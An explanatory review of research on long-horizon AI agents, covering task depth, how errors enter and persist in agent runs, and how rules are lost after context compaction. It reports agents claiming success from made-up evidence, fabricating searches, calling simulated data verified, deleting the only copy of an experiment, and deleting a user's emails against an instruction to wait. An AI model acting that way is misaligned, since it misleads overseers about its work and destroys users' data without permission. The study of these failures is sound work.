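METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they have many parts. It counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share them. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. But this principle only guides the choice of tasks, and a task's recorded time doesn't show how closely the task follows it. Two five-hour tasks could differ greatly in how many of their steps depend on earlier ones.

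### Work and depth

The number of turns an agent takes doesn't measure dependence either. An agent can take many turns on a short task because it gets stuck, as in the Alex Turner run, or because it does separate jobs one at a time when a single script could do them all.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a terminal. A turn is one reply from the model, which can contain many commands.

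- Work = the fewest lines of commands and file content that complete the task, if everything about the computer is known in advance
- Depth = the fewest turns that are sure to be enough, whatever the agent finds on the computer in the details that its instructions leave open

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to create 40 accounts on a server and gives a name, a group and a storage limit for each. The agent has to write out the details of every account, so the work is at least 40 lines. But no account depends on another and the instructions contain everything the agent needs, so it can send all the commands in one reply. The depth is therefore one, even if a cautious agent creates the accounts one by one over 40 turns.

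By contrast, one of Huang and colleagues' test tasks involves very little typing but needs at least six turns. It has six steps, and each takes only one short command. The researchers encrypted the instructions and data for each step with the answer to the previous one, so the agent has to read the result of one command before it can know what the next should be.

In another test task, each of ten steps also needs the previous answer, but the agent can read all the instructions from the start. It can write a script that passes each answer to the next step, and so finish in two or three turns. Depth is therefore the number of times the model has to look at a result before deciding what to do, which can be much smaller than the number of operations in a dependency chain. For example, a running total of 200 invoices takes 200 additions, each depending on the one before, but a single script can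 do them all.

Errors can therefore still spread in a task of low depth, since one misread invoice would spoil every later total even if the agent took only one turn. Greater depth means the model has to interpret a result and choose the next action more often. Each time, it could make a new mistake or notice an earlier one.

### How deep are existing tasks?

To estimate depth, Huang and colleagues tell an agent how many turns it has and stop it when it reaches that limit. They try limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, with up to two attempts at each, and record the lowest limit at which the agent passes. A model that rarely combines commands in one turn would make tasks look deeper than they are, so they use two models that are good at combining them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and take the lower of the two limits.

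The researchers sampled 734 tasks from six collections. AI systems generated the tasks in TMax, FACET, SETA and RST, and people wrote or reviewed those in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld. The table gives medians for the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved. Its last row covers a set of tasks that the researchers made deliberately deep. Turns are counted in the model's shortest successful run without a limit. Work is the number of lines in a reference solution, or in the model's own commands for TMax, which has no reference solutions.

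| Collection | Turns taken | Depth | Work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 5 | 1 | 58 |
| FACET | 7 | 2 | 204 |
| SETA | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| RST | 7 | 2 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8 | 1 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| New deep tasks | 45 | 40 | 315 |

Of the 296 AI-generated tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, 278 (94%) needed no more than three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks needed only one turn, so an agent could pass them without reading any output. The average of 16.3 turns per task reported for TMax reflects how its agent worked more than what the tasks required.

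Huang and colleagues conclude that methods for generating tasks have mostly added work without adding depth. But the human-made tasks were almost as shallow. Only 11 of the 105 that the model solved had a depth of five or more. A benchmark can therefore have realistic tasks written by experts and still be a poor test of how agents handle long chains of decisions.

These figures probably make the collections look somewhat shallower than they are. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 333 of the 734 tasks, so those have no depth estimate. Most of them came from FACET and RST, where it solved only about a quarter of the sample, and some could be much deeper than the tasks it solved. A lucky guess can also lower the estimate. If an agent correctly assumes that a program is the usual version, it can pass without checking, even though the definition of depth has to allow for other versions. On tasks of depth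 one, the model wrote about twice as much text when it had only one turn as when it had no limit. It seems to have compensated for not being able to check by reasoning about what it would probably find.

### Are deeper tasks harder?

If depth itself makes tasks harder, models should pass deep tasks less often than shallow ones that involve the same amount of work. Huang and colleagues tested this with published results from other models on the 105 solved human-made tasks. They ranked the tasks by depth, work and pass rate, then measured the correlation between depth and pass rate, controlling for work.

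Deeper tasks tended to have lower pass rates, but the correlation was moderate (−0.31). For the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks alone, it was −0.49. After the researchers controlled for depth, the number of turns an agent took had little correlation with the pass rate (0.06, confidence interval −0.18 to 0.26). The people who wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks also tended to rate the deeper ones as harder.

Another comparison comes closer to separating length from dependence. Huang and colleagues divided the human-made tasks into four groups, according to whether their depth and work were high or low. They expressed each task's pass rate as a percentile within its collection, so a lower number means a harder task. Tasks with both high depth and high work averaged 0.29, while the other three groups averaged between 0.53 and 0.59. In this sample, tasks were harder only when the agent had a lot of work to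 do and had to do it in stages.

The test is partly circular, because the researchers measure depth by whether a model passes. A model may fail a hard task even when the limit allowed enough turns, which would make the task look deeper than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both of its runs without a limit, where such failures should be rare. The correlation for the human-made tasks strengthened to −0.43, which suggests that accidental failures weren't producing it.

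Depth is harder to separate from unfamiliarity. An agent can write a script in advance for outcomes it expects, even if the script has to choose between several of them. It needs another turn when it meets something it didn't foresee, such as an old program with unusual default settings. Deep tasks will therefore tend to involve obscure software, and models might fail them because they know too little about it. Depth can also come from things unrelated to decisions. The test software waits at most 60 seconds for a command, so a program that takes five minutes to build can use up five turns.

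### Six models on deep tasks

The 105 new tasks are designed so that later steps depend on earlier ones. An AI agent wrote each task in parts, called segments, while working on a real software system. It carried out each segment before writing the next, which started from the resulting state. Most tasks have six segments. Each contains a key step where the usual method goes wrong on that system, sometimes without an error message, so an agent has to read the output and change its approach.

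In one task, the agent has to prepare a VPN plugin, package it, and move it to another folder. In the third segment, the agent has to make part of the plugin work with version 2.4.9 of the program pppd. Copying the file into that version's folder succeeds, but pppd searches a different folder when it is given only the plugin's name. The agent can find out whether the copy works only by loading it from its full path. In later segments, the agent packages and moves the same files. The reference solution has 162 lines, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's shortest successful run took 37 turns.

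To check that the segments depend on each other, Huang and colleagues removed a segment's key step from the reference solution and then ran the solution to the next segment. The next segment failed in 421 of 500 cases (84%). This is direct evidence that an omission in one segment can spoil the next, even when the later work is correct. However, the reference solution is a fixed list of commands, and a good agent might notice the problem and fix it.

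Each of six models had two attempts per task with up to 150 turns. The segment column gives the average share of segments a model passed before its first failure.

| Model | Passed whole task | Segments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% |

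The models weren't all scored on the same tasks, because safety systems refused some tasks for the two leading models. Huang and colleagues left out 15 tasks for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 7 for GPT-6.1 Sol. All six models had results for 90 tasks, and 29 of those tasks weren't passed by any model.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates give about 46% and 16%, so a moderate difference per segment becomes nearly a threefold difference for the whole task. Huang and colleagues see this as consistent with the compounding that Sinha and colleagues describe. But the averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power must give the share of runs that passed all six segments, apart from rounding, whether the chance of failure rose, fell or stayed the same from one segment to the next.

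The scoring also prevents an agent from going back to fix an earlier segment after finding a problem in a later one, which people often do on real projects. A program checks each segment when the agent reports the segment finished, and a failure ends the run.

Some failures had little to do with depth. In one task, GPT-6 Luna had to run five operations on a cluster of servers in a fixed order and save a log. It sent all five commands in one turn, but the first prompted for confirmation and took the commands after it as the answer. The log then showed the operations in the wrong order, and the model declared the segment finished without reading the output. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash each submitted unchecked work within three turns in about a fifth of their runs. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke its terminal session in 13% of runs, mostly by running commands that closed it.

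### Making a short task longer

When different tasks are compared, the longer ones may be harder for some reason other than length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore start with short tasks that agents can usually do and make them longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the number of actions an ideal agent would need.

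Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as one or two extra permission checks before it changes a file. Breadth extension joins separate tasks. In one web task, for example, the agent has to find out what customers say about a brush, what the latest canceled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. They recommend depth extension for operating-system and database tasks, and breadth extension for websites and robots.

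They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks in these four domains and collected over 3,100 trajectories. In every domain, success fell sharply once tasks were lengthened past a certain point, rather than declining in proportion to the lengthening. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while success on operating-system and database tasks stayed moderate through more of it. After the collapse, the two models had similar, low success rates in the web, operating-system and database domains, so the longer tasks there no longer showed which model was better.

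On tasks where a simulated two-armed robot moves colored cubes, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. It would take about 12 independent tasks, each with a 93% success rate, to bring the combined rate down to 41%. The second-shortest tasks surely contain far fewer than 12 of the shortest ones, so more chances to fail can't alone explain the drop.

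A better explanation is that the parts of a robot task interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues mention that stacking one pair of objects can knock over another. The model also writes its whole plan before the robot moves, so it can't respond when something goes wrong. Huang and colleagues' method gives any of these tasks that the model passes a depth of one, because the model takes only one turn. Dependencies within a plan can evidently make a task very hard, even if the agent never has to read a result. The samples are small, though. All the success rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks at each level and three attempts per task.

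Separate tasks can also affect each other on the web. In one failed run of the shopping task, the agent tried to open a homepage for the question about the brush, got an error page, and repeated the action twice. An agent that gets stuck like this uses up time it needed for the other two questions, even though their answers don't depend on the first.

HORIZON doesn't report a direct test of length against dependence, which would extend the same tasks in depth and in breadth to the same number of actions. If depth extension lowered success much more than breadth extension, dependence would be the likely cause. Comparing domains can't replace this test, because websites and databases differ in many other ways. The choice of starting tasks also makes the decline look steeper. For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5-mini had solved in a preliminary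 run. Some of these successes were probably lucky, so the model's real success rate before any lengthening may have been below 100%.

They also argue that as tasks get longer, planning errors and memory problems become the main causes of failure. Planning errors include splitting a goal into the wrong parts, and memory problems include both losing information and ignoring an instruction that is still in the context. This is plausible, since a longer task requires more planning and produces more text to keep track of. But the published breakdown of failures is by domain, not length, so it can't show whether the causes change as tasks get longer. It also gives only limited support to the claim about memory, since memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% are planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems in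 the environment and mistakes carried over from earlier steps.

A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers compared some of them with human judgments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two experts had a kappa of 0.61 with each other on 40 failed runs, and the model had a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator, also on 40 runs. The model's higher kappa may only mean that it had learned how that annotator applied the categories. Forty runs are also little more than 1% of the collection, too few to show how reliable the labels are for each of seven categories in four domains.

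## Where do errors enter in real agent runs, and why do they persist?

Somebody has to read the whole record of a run to find out when it went wrong and whether the agent could have saved it. Rahman and colleagues did this for 2,518 trajectories. Of these, 1,851 come from Terminal-Bench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands (the paper calls this computer use). Another 565 come from versions of SWE-bench, where it fixes reported problems in real software, and 102 from BixBench, where it analyzes biological data. The software and terminal runs used five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents probably make fewer mistakes.

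### Which mistakes start the trouble?

Two annotators independently looked for the first decision in each run that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Their agreement was good for such a judgment, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one, but they still disagreed on a fair number of cases. The software and terminal runs also have a label for every step, which gives 6,967 mistakes to classify.

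A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted these mistakes into ten families and judged whether each mistake was a root error or a cascade error. The table shows six of the families. The values in the last column come from multiplying out the published percentages.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root errors within the family | Number of root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid or repeated command | 45% | 35% | about 1,100 |
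| Planning | 24% | 46% | about 770 |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 11% | 69% | about 520 |
| Tools and environment | 7% | 75% | about 360 |
| Misjudging its own progress | 4% | 19% | about 60 |
| Memory | 1% | 74% | about 60 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that bad reasoning and planning start failures and that bad actions are mostly symptoms. Comparing first mistakes with all mistakes supports this. Reasoning and planning account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while action accounts for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. But action errors are so common that they still include more root errors than any other family. Typing the wrong file name can start a chain of errors just as misunderstanding the task can.

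Root errors make up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third, as more mistakes follow from earlier ones. These figures depend on a model's classification of each mistake as root or cascade. A second model classified the same mistakes, and its agreement with the first had a kappa of 0.64.

### After the first mistake

In 69.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never recovered. In 38.5% its reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% it kept acting without correcting it. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had printed an error message. They caught the mistake without such a message in only about one run in seven.

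Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three a "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of these runs. If the three were independent, it would occur in roughly 19% (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). It is rarer because agents overlooked mistakes most often in software engineering, where they also recovered most often.

The step labels also show that mistakes cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

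We can put these rates into a two-state model where the chance that a step is wrong depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and b the chance after a wrong one. A wrong stretch lasts one step, plus a second with probability b, a third with probability b², and so on, so its average length is 1 ÷ (1 − b) steps. By the same reasoning, a correct stretch lasts 1 ÷ a steps on average. The long-run share of wrong steps is a ÷ (a + 1 − b).

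| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong stretch | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average correct stretch | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Share of wrong steps, according to the model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The last two rows agree well, but this is a weak test of the model. Every wrong stretch has a beginning and an end, so the two rates almost determine the share of wrong steps, whatever the real process is. The average length of a stretch is reliable for the same reason, but the spread of lengths is not. In the model, fewer than one wrong stretch in 100 lasts ten steps or more, even in computer use. But real agents sometimes get stuck in loops, and if long loops are common in the data, most of the other stretches must be shorter than the average.

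### Correct steps on a damaged state

Such short stretches of wrong steps seem inconsistent with so many failed runs. Under the model, agents should take correct steps about 95% of the time in software engineering and 89% in computer use. Yet computer-use agents solved the task in only 19% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how both can be true. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository and got an error saying that it was not in one.

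Writing a page was a sensible action at each of those steps, and the pages themselves may have been fine. But the agent was still wrong about where it was, and the files were still in the wrong place. Writing more pages could not correct either problem, just as correct additions can't repair a wrong running total. The two-state model describes only whether the latest step was right, so its "correct" state includes both agents that are on course and agents that are working competently from an earlier, uncorrected mistake.

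Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,794 runs by seven models on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that errors come early and symptoms appear late. In the 1,184 failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. The median failed run was 27 steps long. In about four in ten runs, there were no steps between the decisive error and the point where the run became unrecoverable.

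Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they judge a run "unrecoverable" in hindsight. The term marks the point after which the agent made no successful repair, even if one was still possible. They place that point at step 6 in the website run, but the agent could presumably have found the repository and copied its pages there at step 23.

Most failed agents kept working after the point of no return, and only 18% stopped soon after it. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent could tell that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually starting at or after the point of no return.

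Giving agents more steps didn't help much either. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates under different step limits. GPT-5 solved 47% of tasks with a limit of 40 steps and no more with a limit of 150, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 38% to 42%.

Rahman and colleagues report that annotators marked the last step correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. This figure includes many runs that contain no wrong step at all and so can't end on one. Without those runs, their published percentages imply that about 41% of failures in software engineering and 78% in computer use ended on a step marked correct.

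An agent can also make a lasting mistake and still solve its task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished the task and passed. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in all, three quarters of them irreversible.

### Does one mistake cause the next?

The 3.0% and 40.4% figures pool easy and hard tasks, and stronger and weaker models. Pooling alone can produce a jump of this size, so the jump isn't strong evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes.

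Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step in nine runs out of ten. In the tenth, the task is too hard and the chance is 50%. No mistake affects any other. Most wrong steps then come from the hard runs, so the step after a wrong one usually comes from a hard run too. Across all the runs, the error rate is 3.6% after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one, almost the same as in the software-engineering data. The example is extreme, but it shows that the two rates can't establish that one error causes another.

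We can remove some of this effect by leaving out the 1,328 of 2,416 software and terminal runs that contain no wrong steps. These clean runs lower the error rate after correct steps but can't affect the rate after wrong ones. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, drawn from the same collection, flawed runs average 28 and 35 steps in the two domains. If those lengths hold for the whole collection, leaving out the clean runs raises the error rates after a correct step from 3.0% and 5.3% to roughly 7% and 12%. The increase in error rate after a wrong step then shrinks from 14-fold and 11-fold to about fivefold. This correction goes slightly too far because it keeps only runs that are certain to contain a mistake, and it doesn't account for differences in difficulty among the flawed runs.

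The way annotators found the mistakes may also make the recorded mistakes cluster. Most of the software and terminal runs, and their original step labels, come from Li and colleagues. Their annotators started from the failed test in each failed run, found the step that had produced the error, and traced it back through the earlier decisions that led to it. This method is good for finding the origin of a failure, but it selects wrong steps because of their links to other wrong steps and may miss an isolated slip that did no harm. Difficulty also varied widely in their collection. Of 340 task categories, all five models could solve 66 and none could solve 65.

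A better comparison would keep the model and the task the same. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times, and selected the cases where a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee called a tool normal for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it, and unusual otherwise. After an agent called an unusual tool, the chance that its next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. This estimate compares calls within the same run, so overall task difficulty and model ability can't explain it.

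However, using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that reads five files with an uncommon tool makes five unusual calls in a row, even if the tool works. One awkward part of a task could also require several unusual tools. Lee's result shows that departures from the normal route cluster within a run, but the first departure may not have caused the others.

To test whether an early mistake causes wrong outcomes, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one value in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, with the same model and task in each pair, the change raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose by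 44.7 percentage points. Gurram treats this last figure as descriptive because he selected those runs by what happened after the change.

An early mistake can therefore cause a wrong result, and it does more damage when nothing reports an error. But the tasks were short and simulated, and the models were fairly old. The agents also failed more than half the time without any interference, partly because the harness didn't specify which parameters each tool needed. The experiment mostly measures whether an early mistake carries through to later steps, not whether it causes new ones. An agent that reports Manchester's weather as London's may only be repeating the first mistake. The best evidence that old mistakes cause new ones is still self-conditioning in the running-sum test, where Sinha and colleagues controlled the history. For real agents, some of the jump is probably causal, but these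 studies don't show how much.

### Why noticing a mistake isn't enough

In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. Software projects often have tests, which can expose a mistake when they fail and confirm the repair when they pass. On many terminal tasks, an agent may realize that something is wrong but have no equivalent way to locate the fault or confirm a fix. On science tasks, agents tended both to miss their mistakes and to fail to fix them, though there were few runs.

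This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the figures neatly. An agent that changes its code because a test failed has noticed a problem in the ordinary sense, and Rahman and colleagues count reactions to error messages as noticing, so it is odd that software agents failed to notice so many of the mistakes they recovered from. Perhaps they fixed the code without mentioning the mistake in their reasoning.

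Many of the mistakes in software runs may also have been minor. A first mistake appears in 44% of the solved software runs and 50% of the failed ones, so making one is a weak predictor of whether the agent will succeed. In computer use, a first mistake appears in 23% of solved runs and 57% of failed ones. Li and colleagues' annotators treated successful runs differently from failed ones. In the successful runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent tried and later reversed. If the later study counted some of these steps as mistakes, recovery in software engineering would look easier than it is. The two domains also differ in difficulty, and Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast between them as only directional.

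Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either domain. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. Computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Combining the domains would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed mistakes more often on the computer-use (terminal) tasks, where recovery was rare.

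Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Where signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed runs.

The two findings are compatible if acting on a problem matters more than acknowledging it. In another run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to create a shared directory and got the message "sudo: not found", which means that sudo, the program for running commands as an administrator, isn't installed. The agent noticed the message but concluded that it lacked permission. It then built the directory in the wrong place, and its final checks confirmed that the settings there were correct. False premises of this kind caused 31% of decisive errors, more than any other cause, while missing knowledge caused 24%.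 However, the gap between 92% and 37% can't show how much responding helps, because it compares successes with failures. Agents may respond better on easy tasks, which they were more likely to solve anyway.

A sensible response to a problem can still make a run fail. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated or incomplete information during simulated household tasks. They then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. The fresh look rescued some runs and ruined others that would have succeeded. The study tested only one small model, Qwen3-14B, but its design separates the ability to detect that something is wrong from the ability to know which response will help. Other studies tend to combine the two.

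### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues, who also traced the Alex Turner run, studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, to see what the agents could have known before they failed. In the runs where they could measure it, the error that led to the failure entered a median of 18% of the way through. Many of the runs were short, so this was often the second or third step. The most common origins were bad decisions (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a search that no agent had carried out.

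In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents ignored it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In nearly half of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already in the record when the error entered.

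An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded in some way in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, and the same problem came back in another form.

Claude, a language model, did all the annotation. Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often people would agree with it, but they did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. The human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which isn't necessarily the step where the error began. Claude's choice was within one step of the human one in 59% of these runs. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier choice can be reasonable, since a plan may contain a false assumption well before any agent acts on it.

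The sample also makes agents look worse at using evidence than they are, because it contains only failed runs. If an agent saw the contrary evidence, corrected the error and finished the task, its run couldn't appear in the study. The 88% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

Some of the errors came from the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of the runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed one of the subordinate agents for 21 of these 25 failures, most often the one that browses the web.

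### Failures without a turning point

Rahman and colleagues found no early mistake in about 43% of the failed runs, so those runs don't support the account in which one early mistake spoils the rest. The next table sorts all 2,518 runs by result and by whether the annotators could identify a first mistake. The approximate figures are calculated from the published percentages.

| | First mistake identified | No first mistake identified |
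|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 800 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

Rahman and colleagues define a run as having no first mistake when every step in it is correct, so this label on the 588 runs means only that the annotators found no wrong step. The researchers describe these runs as diffuse failures, which build up gradually through several weak decisions. That may be right for many of them, but an agent could also have run out of time, lacked a piece of knowledge, or tried one reasonable approach after another on a task it couldn't do.

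The number of failures with a turning point also depends on what annotators are asked. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to all 1,184 of their failed runs. They also found errors in 71% of successful runs, whereas Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in only 23% of solved terminal runs. The two studies cover mostly the same agents and models, and 71% of Zhao and colleagues' runs come from Li and colleagues' collection, which also supplied most of Rahman and colleagues' runs. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the annotation rules than from the agents. Zhao and colleagues look back from the failure for the error that determined it, and they count gaps in knowledge, while Rahman and colleagues ask whether a decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Because the two studies share so much of their source data, they aren't independent evidence that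 errors come early.

Lee's results also point towards gradual failure. He compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, and measured how closely the tools they had used matched the normal set. The two groups did not clearly differ over the first half of the run. A small gap appeared at the three-quarter mark and had grown by the end. Lee concludes that agents go wrong gradually instead of through a single mistake. But his measure records only the names of the tools, so it can miss an early mistake in how an agent uses one. For example, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder used the same terminal as it would have in the right one.

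If early mistakes were decisive and easy to see, the first few steps of a run should reveal whether it will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with large collections of repeated attempts. It scored each prediction method by the chance that the method rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of coding runs, a method that ignored the run itself and used only the model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945. The score was this high because most comparisons were between runs of different tasks, and some tasks are much harder than others.

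That method dropped to 0.5 when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task. A method that read the first five turns scored 0.54, rising to 0.65 after 20 turns. On another collection of 67,000 coding runs, predictions were no better than guessing even after 20 turns. Either the decisive mistakes tend to come later than Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest, or they come early and leave few traces that these methods can detect. The website run shows that the second is possible.

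The success of the first method also shows how much depends on the task. When a model almost always fails at a task, its first wrong step may only be the first sign that the task is beyond it, and correcting that step would just lead to another error. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues corrected the first mistake and let the agent continue, so their figures don't show which runs a single correction would have saved.

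## Why do agents lose track of earlier constraints?

An agent can do its task competently and still break a rule it received at the start. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told her agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b was asked to go through a mailbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing while it had the full history. After the harness replaced the history with a summary and told the agent to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

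### Three causes and a test

An agent may break an earlier constraint because the constraint is no longer in its context, because it is there but has too little influence on the agent's next decision, or because the agent takes it into account and acts against it anyway. All three can look like forgetting, so a label such as HORIZON's category of forgotten instructions isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

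To tell these causes apart, a researcher can replay the run from just before the violation and change only where and how often the constraint appears. If the constraint was missing, restoring it should help. If it was already there, a second copy at the end gives the agent no new information, so any improvement must come from the copy's position or the repetition. An agent that still violates the constraint with the copy present has either misunderstood it or disregarded it.

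Wang and colleagues ran most of this test with six rules, one of which lets the agent draft emails but leaves sending them to the user. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and the rule was in the first message.

| What the agent had in its context | Rule followed |
|---|---|
| Full history, rule never stated | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule stated at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history that contained the rule | 31.8% |
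| Summary, with the rule restated after it | 99.7% |

The agent happened to follow the rule in about 28% of cases where nobody had stated it, so the summaries preserved almost none of the rule's effect. This loss is the first cause. The gap between 73.4% and 99.7% is evidence for the second, because the rule was in the context both times. But the last context was also far shorter, so length may explain the gap as much as position does. The third cause can explain almost nothing here, though the agent had little to gain from breaking these rules.

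Restating the rule worked less well in the inbox test, where the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the original task was to suggest deletions. When that happens, the agent has both the restated rule and a wrong description of its task. If it deletes emails, it is hard to tell whether it followed the wrong description or ignored the rule.

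### Information that is present but far away

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than at the beginning or end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with 20 documents per question and the answer in only one of them. Moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points in English. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference was 6.8 points.

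*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the bias comes from the transformer's structure and exists before training begins. If so, training evidently compensates for most of it, at least when the model searches only 20 documents.

The effect returns when the target is harder to pick out from the surrounding text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school math problem among similar problems and tested nine models with up to 64,000 tokens of text. Three of the four newest models did about as well with the target in the middle as at the end when the surrounding problems came with worked solutions. Without those solutions, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower with the target in the middle. In 8,000-token prompts, adding a second copy of the target at the end brought every model to within four points of its accuracy with the target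 only at the end.

When the older models answered incorrectly, they often seem to have correctly solved one of the surrounding problems instead of the target. With the target in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when the target was at the end. An agent could similarly act on an old request or a finished subtask in its history instead of its current instructions.

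*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) showed that models also do worse when a user gives the details of a request over several messages instead of all at once, even though the model has the same information by the last message. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

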